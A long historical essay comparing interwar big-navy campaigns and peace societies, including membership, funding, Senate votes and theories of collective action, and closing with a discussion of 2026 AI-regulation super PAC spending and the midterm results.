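During the war the Navy League raised money from far more children than ever joined it. In 1916 it started a fund for a hospital ward for disabled sailors, in memory of Jack Cornwell, a sixteen-year-old sailor who died of wounds after the Battle of Jutland. Schoolchildren throughout Britain and the empire gave a penny each. *The Navy League and the Air League of the British Empire* puts the first instalment at £18,000, which would mean more than four million contributions at a penny each. The donations show how many people the league could reach in wartime with a moving story, but not how many supported a larger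 fleet.

### Affiliated and paying members in New Zealand

The LNU also enrolled whole organisations, such as churches, as corporate members. Their effect on a branch's numbers is easiest to see in New Zealand, where newspapers printed the annual reports of both LNU and Navy League branches.

In August 1930 the LNU branch in New Plymouth, a provincial town, had 75 members, twice as many as a year earlier. According to the newspaper report *League of Nations Union*, the branch represented "approximately 1500" people once its five corporate members were included, which works out to about 285 people per corporate member. Some of the people in those five bodies had probably never heard of the LNU, and others may have opposed it.

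The Auckland Star's *Highly Successful Year* (1938) reported that the Navy League's Auckland branch had grown from 408 adult members to 614 in a year. The table uses the lower figure.

| How to count the LNU branch | LNU, New Plymouth, 1930 | Navy League, Auckland, 1937 | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone it claimed to represent | About 1,500 | 408 | LNU, by 3.7 to 1 |
| Individual members only | 75 | 408 | Navy League, by 5.4 to 1 |

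Which branch was larger depends on how the League of Nations Union (LNU) branch's members are counted. The two branches were in different towns, and Auckland was much larger, so neither way of counting shows what New Zealanders thought about navies. The LNU's strongest New Zealand branch is a fairer match for the Auckland Navy League. During the Depression it had 707 individual members, slightly more than the Auckland Navy League had in 1938. It also had forty corporate members. If these were as large on average as the ones in New Plymouth, the branch could have claimed to represent about 12,000 people, roughly twenty times the Auckland Navy League's membership.

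The same method would give an implausible figure for Britain. New Plymouth's branch claimed to represent twenty times as many people as had joined it, and applying that ratio to the British LNU's 400,000 members would give it eight million supporters. But there is no reason to think corporate members were as important nationally as in one small branch. Until someone finds a national count of corporate members, it is safer to use the individual membership, which already gives the LNU a large lead.

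### Money

There is no good figure for the annual income of either British organisation. The League of Nations Union depended entirely on voluntary contributions, mostly subscriptions with some large donations. According to a correction slip in its *Annual Report, 1929* (1930), the money its General Council voted for headquarters each year included headquarters' share of branch members' subscriptions. The rest presumably stayed with the branches, so headquarters' income would understate what members paid, but adding the branches' full income to it would count some subscriptions twice.

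The Navy League's money is hard to add up for a different reason. Its charitable funds, such as the one for the families of dead sailors, were far larger than any known gift to its campaigns. Lady Houston, who thought that Ramsay MacDonald had "treacherously wasted" money on peace conferences, gave £5,000 for the Sea Cadets and a larger sum for propaganda. Adding all these sums together would make the league look like a rich political lobby.

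Subscriptions were less dependable. In its report for 1931 the Navy League admitted that some members had reduced or stopped their payments because of the Depression, though it had expected worse. The Air League's chairman warned in 1932 that his league would go bankrupt without immediate action. Each league charged different amounts for different grades of member, so societies with equal membership could have very different incomes.

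The societies' own accounts also leave out the big-navy side's most valuable support, which came from the armed services. In Britain, the services put on Navy Weeks, fleet reviews and searchlight tattoos, and the American and Japanese navies provided speakers. The peace societies had to pay for much of their publicity from subscriptions and donations. The limitation side had some official help, since Hoover and MacDonald could argue for a treaty from office, but it had no annual public event like Navy Week that families would pay to attend.

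### Letters and newspapers

In February 1928 Coolidge said he was receiving letters from both sides, which suggests that the navy's supporters were not alone in organising. Without a count of the letters, his remark is little help in comparing the two sides' public support. Even a count would have had to separate unprompted letters from those that a society had asked its members to send.

Petitions can also overstate support for a cause. Not all the Japanese who signed appeals for mercy towards Inukai's killers in 1933 necessarily opposed the London Treaty. Some may have admired the men's sincerity or sympathised with the rural poor.

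The British press was divided. The Labour-supporting *Daily Herald* and the Communist *Daily Worker* criticised the leagues, while Lady Houston used her *Saturday Review* to promote her own right-wing views. The Navy League had members of the popular press on its Executive Committee, and local and national newspapers printed its letters. Editors did not necessarily agree with the letters they printed, since *The Times* also published Gilbert Murray's attack on the Navy League.

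Japanese newspapers mostly backed the treaty in 1930 and reported the speeches of Inukai's killers at length in 1933. This does not mean that readers supported limitation in 1930 and assassination in 1933, because newspapers could change their emphasis faster than readers changed their minds.

### What ministers thought the public wanted

Private government discussions are in one respect better evidence of public opinion than newspapers, because ministers had to judge it before deciding and had little reason to flatter the peace movement. According to *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932* (1994), the British public had come to accept that arms competition was largely to blame for the First World War. Many people thought the naval race with Germany had been one of the main causes.

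In April 1927 Lord Salisbury, a senior minister in Baldwin's Conservative government, told the Committee of Imperial Defence that the public was "looking forward to some alleviation from the burden" of military spending through international talks. He saw good reasons for Britain to reject one of the proposals under discussion, but thought this might be politically unwise given public opinion in Europe, and especially in England.

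Salisbury was describing a public that wanted to spend less, which is not quite the same as supporting naval parity or a particular limit on cruisers. He also had no poll to rely on. But his party's conference later that year supported Baldwin's refusal to accept limits on Britain's potential naval strength. If a minister in that government thought voters expected a disarmament agreement, the expectation was probably widespread.

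Foreign Office officials and Lord Robert Cecil, a minister and a founder of the League of Nations Union, paid serious attention to women's views on disarmament. When Cecil resigned from the government in August 1927, ministers worried about bad publicity at home and in the United States. This suggests that they thought disarmament had enough supporters to matter, but not that they knew how many.

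### Polls came too late

Regular national sample polls began in the United States in 1935. Before that, nobody had measured opinion on naval limits in a way that included Americans who had not joined a group or written to anyone. Later polls are a poor guide to opinion at the time of the Washington Treaty of 1922 or the London Treaty of 1930, because circumstances had changed greatly. By the start of 1935, Japan had occupied Manchuria and given notice that it was leaving the Washington Treaty. Someone who wanted more warships in 1936 might have thought in 1922 that a treaty made them unnecessary.

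The wording of a poll question matters too. If a pollster had asked whether the government should spend more on the navy, a supporter of the London Treaty who wanted every ship it allowed would have said yes, and so would someone who wanted to abandon all treaties. People with no view on naval ratios, such as an unemployed riveter, might also have said yes because they wanted the shipyard jobs that the British Navy League promised. To separate these groups, a pollster would have needed to ask about the treaty as well as the money, and ideally about people's reasons for their answers.

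Polls from the late 1930s may not reflect public opinion in 1921–30, because interest in naval defence could change quickly, judging by the leagues' membership figures. The Auckland branch grew by half in a single year and attributed this to growing public interest, though better recruiting probably explains some of the increase.

### Were the navalists a minority?

In 1930 Murray described the "militarist party" as a beaten minority. He was encouraging his own supporters in the LNU, so he had every reason to sound confident. But he meant only the people who had objected to an agreement, and for Britain the evidence supports him. The LNU was much larger than the Navy League, and even Conservative ministers thought the public expected something from the negotiations.

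The Boy Scouts, which some Edwardian critics had seen as military training for children, also became more internationalist after the war. The historian Scott Johnston, quoted in Thompson's *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, concludes that the public was now sending its children to internationalist organisations rather than cadet programmes. Johnston overstates the contrast, since thousands of boys still joined the cadets, but the Scouts had good reason to think that military training would put parents off.

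Thompson's best evidence that militarism was not marginal is the size of the crowds at military displays. In *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* he lists the RAF display at Hendon, the Aldershot tattoo and Navy Weeks among these events, and writes that some displays drew over a million visitors a year, more than twice the LNU's peak membership. He argues that membership totals understate the leagues' importance, because the leagues also had prominent supporters, helped to organise displays and reached people who never joined.

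Attendance is a much weaker commitment than membership, though. A visitor might go once for the fireworks, while an LNU member had to pay a subscription every year. Anyone who went to both Hendon and Aldershot would also be counted twice. But this doesn't justify dismissing Thompson's evidence, because the displays alarmed some supporters of disarmament at the time. In 1927 J. M. Kenworthy, a Labour MP, asked what chance the "feeble propaganda" of the peace societies had against them. In 1933 a correspondent of *The Daily Telegraph* asked why foreigners should give up nationalism when the English, who were urging them to disarm, were enjoying tattoos and mock battles.

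The people watching may not have seen any contradiction. The LNU accepted some parts of popular military culture, so some of its members were probably in the crowds. Kenworthy became a vice-president of the Air League the year after he published his warning, when its secretary general wanted to show that it was not attached to one party. Even MacDonald supported some of the two leagues' activities. He once said of the navy, "Our Navy is no mere superfluity to us. It is us."

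Murray and Thompson can therefore both be largely right about Britain. Most people who took an interest in the issue probably wanted a treaty, and many of them also enjoyed seeing the fleet and expected it to be strong. The limitation side's advantage in numbers was greatest on whether to negotiate at all. The two sides may have been much closer on whether Britain should build every ship a treaty allowed, because the LNU's 400,000 members did not have to agree on the answer.

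## Which government decisions did the big-navy campaigns change?

A campaign changed a decision only if the government would probably have decided differently without it. This is hard to show, because ministers and senators sometimes did what navalists wanted for their own reasons. Every decision the campaigns might have influenced has at least one strong rival explanation.

| Decision | What the big-navy side wanted | What happened | Strongest rival explanation |
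|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote on the Washington Treaty, 1922 | Higher limits | Senate consented, 74 to 1 | Limitation was popular and a building race was expensive |
| British position at Geneva, 1927 | Freedom for Britain to fix its own naval strength | Government refused to compromise on cruisers | Admiralty advice and ministers' own views |
| British position at London, 1930 | No further reduction | Government signed the treaty | MacDonald already wanted an agreement |
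| Senate vote on the London Treaty, 1930 | Delay or rejection | Senate consented, 58 to 9 | The president and leading senators of both parties supported it |
| American naval funding, 1933 | Every ship the treaties allowed | $238 million for 32 warships | Unemployment, and a new president who liked the navy |
| Vinson–Trammell Act, 1934 | Every ship the treaties allowed | Congress authorised a full treaty fleet | The navy's own plans, jobs, and Japan after Manchuria |
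| Japan's notice of withdrawal, 1934 | An end to the ratios | Cabinet gave notice | The naval staff's power, and Manchuria |

### The Senate and the treaties

The Senate approved the Washington Treaty by 74 votes to 1, according to JFK+50's *Ten Year Holiday on Naval Production* (2022), a blog post that retells the news of 29 March 1922. Joseph France, a Maryland Republican, cast the only vote against. Opponents needed 26 of the 75 votes to block the treaty.

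This vote is a poor test of the campaign's strength, because the campaign barely existed outside the navy. A U.S. Navy history page describes arms limitation as a popular cause that President Harding took up to "build political capital".

A few days earlier, however, the Senate had consented to another treaty from the Washington conference by only 67 to 27, after rejecting 31 amendments and reservations, according to Westcott's *Notes on International Affairs from March 5 to April 5*. This was the Four-Power Treaty, which committed the United States, Britain, Japan and France to confer about disputes over their Pacific islands. It would have failed if five supporters had changed sides. So more than a quarter of the senators were willing to vote against a treaty that month, but almost none would vote against limits on battleships.

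In the campaign against the London Treaty of 1930, the Navy League asked the Senate to delay its hearings because the treaty was so complicated. By Price's count, 21 of the 25 senior naval officers who testified opposed the treaty, including all ten members of the General Board. Some of them were poor witnesses. Rear-Admiral J. V. Chase wanted more cruisers with 8-inch guns, but questioning by Senator David Reed showed that he had never been aboard one.

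Hiram Johnson of California, George Moses of New Hampshire and a third senator wrote a minority report that called the agreement "a billion dollar treaty for the purchase of naval inferiority", as quoted in the New Zealand Herald's *London Naval Treaty* (1930). Hoover calculated that the treaty would save the country a billion dollars. Both figures could be right, since building up to the limits would be expensive but an unlimited race might cost even more.

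The Senate went home without voting, and Hoover called it back in July. The opponents then tried to adjourn the session for lack of a quorum of 49 senators, but Time reported that 58 answered the first roll call. Frederick Hale of Maine set up model cruiser guns in a corner of the chamber. Johnson proposed to let the United States build cruisers with either size of gun whatever the treaty said, and lost by 57 to 8, according to the Auckland Star (1930). The treaty passed on 21 July by 58 to 9, and opponents had needed 23 votes to defeat it. Twenty-nine senators did not vote, so the tally is not a complete count of opinion, but Johnson's side had good reason to bring its supporters to Washington.

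Price gives Reed most of the credit for the treaty's passage. Both presidents had put senators from each party on their delegations, with Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood going to the 1921 conference, as EBSCO's reference article notes, and Reed and Joseph Robinson going to London. During the London talks, Reed and Robinson cabled Hale and Claude Swanson, a Virginia Democrat, asking them to prepare the Senate to accept eighteen heavy cruisers instead of the twenty-one the General Board wanted. Hale still voted against the treaty, but Swanson did not.

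Hoover told the Senate that an "overwhelming majority" of Americans rejected the views of the treaty's opponents (Miller Center, *Message Regarding London Naval Treaty*, 1930). He had no poll to support this, but few senators seem to have thought that supporting the treaty would hurt them with voters.

### The British positions of 1927 and 1930

At Geneva in 1927, the British government refused to compromise on cruisers, as the Navy League wanted. But ministers did not need the league to persuade them. The historian Dick Richardson, cited in *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, argues that nearly all the cabinet except Lord Robert Cecil were sceptical of or opposed to arms limitation. According to *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932*, there are hints in Foreign Office correspondence that the government recalled its delegates that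 summer to correct Cecil's "weak position" and make sure he understood its policy on cruisers. The Admiralty was also pressing for more cruisers from inside the government. The league's support probably made the refusal easier to defend in public.

Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government signed the London Treaty in 1930, although the league opposed further reduction. MacDonald had wanted an agreement since taking office. In June 1929 the American ambassador reported that the Admiralty would now be more cooperative about disarmament. That December, MacDonald wrote in his diary that he hoped the money saved on ships would help with unemployment, as long as the cuts did not endanger British security. The change of government in 1929 affected British policy far more than anything the league did.

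Thompson concludes that neither the Navy League nor the Air League could claim to have "directly influenced specific governmental decisions regarding disarmament". He thinks they had more influence indirectly, since they provided a "background of political pressure", drew in leading politicians, and could affect how people discussed disarmament.

The best evidence that the campaigns influenced government decisions comes from a cabinet meeting in June 1934. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, proposed spending less on the army and navy and more on the air force. Stanley Baldwin warned his colleagues how the Navy League would react in Parliament and around the country. He was speaking in private, where he had no reason to flatter the league, so he probably did expect trouble. But Baldwin had supported the league's Singapore campaign ten years earlier, and may have been using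 its likely reaction to strengthen his objection. The ministers were also arguing about how to divide the defence budget, not about a treaty.

The league itself claimed much more. It took "a large measure of credit" for the Defence White Paper of 1935, and in its report for 1936 it called its work "a principal factor" in the government's change of mind about disarmament. By then the World Disarmament Conference had failed and Germany was rearming, which would have been reason enough for the government to rearm.

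Philip Noel-Baker, the league's most persistent critic, used almost the same words when he told the Royal Commission on the arms trade that "air interests" had been a "principal factor" in defeating air disarmament. Both the league and Noel-Baker had a motive to make the campaigns sound powerful. The historian Patrick Kyba, whom Thompson quotes, thinks organised pressure against disarmament was "slight" at the time of the conference.

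Noel-Baker also made a more modest and more plausible suggestion, that the propaganda gave an "illusion of public support" to ministers who already opposed disarmament. MacDonald's coalition of 1931–35 tried to govern by consensus, so a department with few allies in the cabinet benefited from the support of a sympathetic society outside government. Thompson thinks the Air League helped the Air Ministry in this way when other officials wanted to abolish bombing.

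### The American rebuilding of 1933–34

When Hoover signed the London Treaty, the American navy was 153,698 tons below its treaty maximum, while the Japanese navy was only 5,728 tons below its own. The Navy League repeated this comparison in letters to newspapers and congressmen. The General Board went further and claimed that the treaty obliged the United States to build the missing ships. Burton French, who led the House subcommittee on naval spending, replied that the limits were "guides beyond which no nation may go". French was right about the treaty, and his view suited Hoover, who was trying to balance the budget. In January 1932 Carl Vinson, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, introduced a bill for 120 warships costing $616 million, but it died in committee.

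Seventeen months later, on 16 June 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the National Industrial Recovery Act and released $238 million of its public works money for 32 warships. BNY Labor History's *The New Deal Yard, 1933-1937, Part 2*, part of a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, lists them as two aircraft carriers, four cruisers, twenty destroyers, four submarines and two gunboats. It was the largest shipbuilding programme since 1916.

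The administration justified the shipbuilding programme as a way to create jobs. Swanson, now secretary of the navy, told the navy yards that unemployment relief was the "keystone" of the programme, and claimed that 85 per cent of the money would go to labour. Frances Perkins, the secretary of labor, said the law's purpose was "not to build ships but to give employment". Macmillan's *How Did the New Deal Contribute to National Defense?*, which quotes her, explains that Roosevelt put the ships in the recovery law because Congress would not support rebuilding the fleet for its own sake.

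Unemployment alone does not explain the change, since millions of Americans were already out of work when Vinson's bill died. Hoover, who was president in 1932, thought the government should spend less in a depression, but Roosevelt was prepared to spend more when he took office in 1933. Roosevelt had also been assistant secretary of the navy under Woodrow Wilson and wanted a larger fleet than the treaties allowed. The Navy League's campaign is a poor explanation for the money, because the league asked for much the same ships under both presidents and Congress funded them only under Roosevelt.

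The case that unions had some influence is stronger. In 1932 the convention of the American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, dismissed the machinists' union's resolution for a large navy, but the federation's executive council soon reversed the decision. The federation's president, William Green, objected to anti-war policies that "wipe out men's jobs" without providing for their future. Roosevelt could then build warships with less risk of offending organised labour, although there is no evidence that he would have stopped without its approval.

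The Vinson–Trammell Act of 1934 was a longer-term plan. The Senate passed it on 6 March by 65 votes to 18, according to Voteview's *73rd Congress > Senate > Vote 131*. BNY Labor History's *The New Deal Yard, 1933* reports that the Act authorised 65 destroyers, 30 submarines, one aircraft carrier and 1,184 aircraft, and approved the six cruisers remaining from the 1929 programme. These ships add up to the total of 102 given in *The Vinson‐Trammel Act*.

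When he signed the bill on 27 March, Roosevelt (1934) denied in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* that it was "a law for the construction of a single additional United States warship". He pointed out that it appropriated no money and only approved building up to the treaty limits, and he hoped the next naval conference would agree on further reductions. This was literally true, but Congress then used public works money to start twenty of the ships at once. Many peace campaigners supported his recovery programme, which may be why he was so anxious to reassure them.

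The navy's advice is a strong rival explanation for the Act. In 1930 the General Board had proposed programmes of five and fifteen years, partly so that the navy would not have to ask Congress to authorise new ships every year. Vinson's bill gave the navy much of this. Japan's actions strengthened the case for building. By 1932 the Japanese navy was at 95 per cent of its treaty strength and the American navy at 65, and Japan had just occupied Manchuria. The need for jobs explains the 1933 money better than the 1934 plan, which would last long after the immediate emergency.

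The shipyards and their allies probably had more effect on where the navy built its ships. Within three days of the recovery law's passage, union representatives from the Brooklyn yard had spoken to a senator and a congressman about getting their share. In 1934 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* boasted that local pressure had brought the yard an old tanker that the navy had meant to overhaul in California. This moved work from California to Brooklyn without enlarging the fleet. The Vinson–Trammell Act also required the navy to build alternate ships in its own yards, a rule that yard workers and their congressmen had good reason to want.

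### Japan's withdrawal

Japan's notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty was the big-navy side's clearest victory, but naval officers did more to bring it about than the navy leagues did. The naval staff's growing power and the occupation of Manchuria would probably have led the cabinet to give notice even without the Japanese navy league's propaganda.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

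The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can often get its way against a much larger one. When a group's campaign succeeds, every member benefits, whether or not he helped. In a very large group, one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so a self-interested member will leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to make it worth paying for the whole campaign himself. Small groups that stand to gain a lot are therefore easier to organise than large groups whose members would each lose a little.

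The 1929 cruiser programme shows how uneven the stakes in naval spending could be. The Act allowed up to $274 million for fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier, or about $2.23 for each of the roughly 122.8 million Americans counted in the 1930 census.

- **Cost per person:** $274 million ÷ 122.8 million = about $2.23, spread over several years.
- **Value of one cruiser to one yard:** up to about $12.75 million. The Act allowed $17 million per cruiser, and this assumes that the yard received three quarters of it for the hull and machinery, as in the 1933 programme.
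- **Profit on one cruiser:** about $2.9 million, if it was as profitable as the *Chester*, an earlier cruiser.

William Shearer received $25,000 for attending the Geneva conference. A shipyard that paid a lobbyist that much would break even if he raised its chance of winning one such contract by less than one percentage point. A citizen who stopped the whole programme single-handedly would save $2.23. Few Americans paid federal income tax in 1929, so many would not have noticed that saving.

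Olson's argument fits the shipyards' dealings fairly well. Three firms could share the cost of a lobbyist, and the yards fought hard for individual contracts. The industry also escaped the government monopoly that a majority of the Nye Committee wanted. The shipbuilders opposed it with an argument much like Olson's, saying that towns around government yards would press politicians so hard that the navy would find it very difficult to cut production.

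The argument fits the navy leagues less well. A retired officer in the Navy League gained no contract from a new cruiser, and any safety it provided was shared equally by people who had never paid a subscription. Olson thought that large groups could overcome this problem by offering benefits only to members, which may describe the American Legion's social life and the British league's cadet units. But the League of Nations Union attracted 400,000 members with little to offer except a cause. Olson thought his theory worked best for economic groups, and people who join a society because they fear another war are not seeking profit.

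### Countermovements and veto points

The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argue in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996) that a countermovement is likely to form when a movement shows signs of success, its aims threaten the interests of some part of the population, and political allies are available to help the opposition.

The British Navy League's change of policy fits this account. In 1921 supporters of naval limitation were succeeding and British naval supremacy was under threat, but the government supported the treaty, so the league's rebels had few powerful allies. In the Singapore campaign of 1924, leading Conservatives supported the league.

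These conditions are better at explaining why a campaign begins than whether it wins. American navalists had all three in 1930. A treaty was close to ratification, and it limited the cruisers they wanted. They also had the support of most senior admirals, Hearst's newspapers and a few determined senators, but only nine senators voted against the treaty.

Meyer and Staggenborg also argue that divided political systems help countermovements, because a side that loses in one place can try again in another. After the Senate vote, the American league turned to the budget and the committees that funded ships. The Washington Treaty's notice clause gave the big-navy side another opportunity, because the treaty could end if navalists won in Tokyo, even if they lost in Washington and London.

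In the United States, treaties needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which should have helped navalists block them, while shipbuilding bills needed majorities in both houses, which should have made them harder to pass. In the Senate, however, navalists lost on treaties and won on shipbuilding.

| Senate vote | For | Against | Share against | Share needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty, 1922 | 74 | 1 | 1% | More than a third |
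| Cruiser bill, 1929 | 68 | 12 | 15% | Half |
| London Treaty, 1930 | 58 | 9 | 13% | More than a third |
| Vinson–Trammell bill, 1934 | 65 | 18 | 22% | Half |

Navalists won the decisions for which they needed the most votes but lost those for which they needed the fewest. A veto point helps only people who have enough votes to use it. Supporters of lower spending, rather than navalists, used veto points successfully when Vinson's 1932 bill died in committee and Hoover refused to send the navy's building plans to Congress.

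Many senators may have seen no contradiction between limiting navies and building ships, which would help explain the results. The 1929 Act let the president suspend construction of the cruisers if he signed a new agreement, and the 1934 Act used the treaty limits as its target. A senator who wanted a fleet equal to Britain's at the lowest possible price could support all four measures.

### Shipyards and the lopsided votes

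The 1922 vote is the hardest case for Olson's argument. Hughes's plan meant scrapping battleships already under construction, so the loss fell heavily on a few shipyards and their workers, while the saving was spread across the country. By Olson's reasoning, the yards should have fought the treaty, but only one senator voted against it. One possible reason is that the yards could not count on the ships even without a treaty, since Congress could stop paying for them.

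Time printed the names of the nine senators who voted against the treaty in 1930, so their states can be compared with the locations of shipyards. The seven private shipyards that the navy wanted to keep in business in 1933 were in Massachusetts, Connecticut, Maine, New York, New Jersey and Virginia. Only three of those states' twelve senators voted against the treaty: Hale of Maine, Hiram Bingham of Connecticut and David Walsh of Massachusetts. No senator from New York, New Jersey or Virginia did, although two of the three firms that had hired Shearer were based in New Jersey and Virginia. Four of the other opponents came from Indiana, Nevada, Oklahoma and Tennessee, which had no ocean shipyards.

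The shipbuilders had much less to fear from the London Treaty than from the Washington Treaty. It postponed new battleships but left the United States with more than 150,000 tons of ships still to build. Shipbuilders could gain more by persuading Congress to pay for those ships than by defeating the treaty.

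## What does the interwar record suggest about organised opposition to restraint on AI?

American shipbuilders of the 1920s needed the government to buy their ships. AI companies sell mostly to other customers, so their political campaigns aim less at winning public money than at preventing or shaping regulation. Some of the disputed rules are forms of AI restraint, meaning binding or agreed limits on how fast or how far companies develop or deploy advanced AI. Others mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing and might not slow anyone down. Groups on both sides of the dispute spent tens of millions of dollars in the 2026 American elections.

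### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, is the largest network of super PACs working against stricter AI rules. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, so they usually buy advertisements for or against them. The network wants a single set of light national AI rules that would override stronger state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker of federal filings, lists a lead committee, an arm for each party, and a fourth committee for candidates who support data centres, the large computing sites where companies train and run AI models.

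The network's committees reported raising $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. These four people supplied about 93 per cent of the money.

Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), but its lead committee reported raising $50.3 million in that period (Federal Election Commission, 2026). The larger figure included money raised by nonprofit groups, which do not have to name their donors.

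Meta, the owner of Facebook, funded separate committees. According to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, Meta put $65 million into four super PACs and got $25 million back in July and August 2026. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. In February, Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) had described a bigger plan, with $45 million for one committee and $65 million for two others. The Daily Beast's lower figure is probably the better guide because it was reported after the refunds.

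Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, began a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, and also has an arm for each party. Transformer's tracker pages *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) show that the Democratic and Republican arms had together raised $29.2 million by the end of September. About 80 per cent of that came from Public First Action, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors either.

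The nonprofit's best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It gave $20 million in February 2026 on condition that nobody used the money to influence federal elections. The election money must therefore have come mainly from other donors, whom the public cannot identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this secrecy on the pro-regulation side. But Citation Needed's *Public First* lists six Anthropic employees who openly gave nearly $3.2 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

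| Network | Aim | Raised, according to federal filings | Spent for or against federal candidates | Total spending reported after the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | $80.8 million | $37.3 million | At least $54 million |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | $29.2 million by 30 September, party arms only | $26.4 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |

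The last column comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated news story. Its totals are higher, probably because they include staff, state races and advertisements about issues instead of candidates. Leading the Future spent more by the narrower measure, but Public First spent more by the wider one.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks clashed most directly in New York. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assembly member, had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, which is so safely Democratic that the primary effectively chose the winner.

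Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Three AI-focused committees on his side spent nearly $19 million in total, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

So the side that spent more lost, but its opponents did not get a congressman who disagreed with Bores about AI. Leading the Future may not have minded. An observer interviewed for Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) doubted that one junior member would affect legislation much and thought the committees wanted to send a message to other candidates. Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, said in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*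 that the network was trying to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting regulation.

Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's supporters also wanted to be able to say they had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the victory. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said he would not give again. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores alone, and suggests that this contest persuaded the industry to be less conspicuous. Bores said the contest had moved AI from a "minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics.

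### The November results

The networks largely withdrew from close races, although Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested in July that the biggest spending might be still to come. A week before the vote, by Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

This makes their success rates hard to interpret. Of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit published its story. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's rate is much higher, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it. A committee that backs likely winners may hope to earn their gratitude rather than to decide elections.

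Its money may have mattered more in crowded primaries. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that its Republican arm helped three candidates win nominations in Texas and paid for nearly half of the advertising for one of them.

The network's largest spending in a competitive general election was $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. In Florida, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in his primary, beat Scott Singer, a Republican on whom Public First had spent about $857,000. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the Florida contest.

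Public First could point to the election to the House of Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that day, and both might have won because their party was popular. The national swing against Republicans also explains much of Leading the Future's trouble in close races.

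Technology companies did better in California's legislative elections. The Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) found that at least nine Democrats with business backing won seats after technology companies and investors spent $50 million or more. In one district, Ada Briceño, a labour leader, led her nearest Democratic rival in her own polling. Special interests, mainly Airbnb, Meta, Google and a cryptocurrency billionaire, then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. She blamed this money for her defeat. Voters usually know less about state legislators than about senators, so advertising may change more minds. But one of the two largest committees said it was not campaigning for any particular issue, and donors such as Airbnb presumably had interests other than AI.

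Helping a candidate win did not guarantee their support afterwards. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

### What voters were asked

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would harm society more than help it. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

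Neither result measures support for slowing or regulating AI. A voter might expect more harm than good from AI and still think the government would make things worse. The second result also combines AI with data centres, which people oppose for local reasons too, such as their effect on electricity bills. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but voters can reject a data centre without having a view on how capable AI models should become.

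David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, disagrees. According to the headline of his commentary, listed on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page, the midterms "weren't really about data centers" and voters wanted "a pause on AI itself". A poll could test this by asking people directly whether they want a pause, and whether they would still want one if China did not pause.

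### The argument over the pace of AI

The firms' leaders disagreed openly in September 2026. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. A letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the same subject. The broadcaster ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

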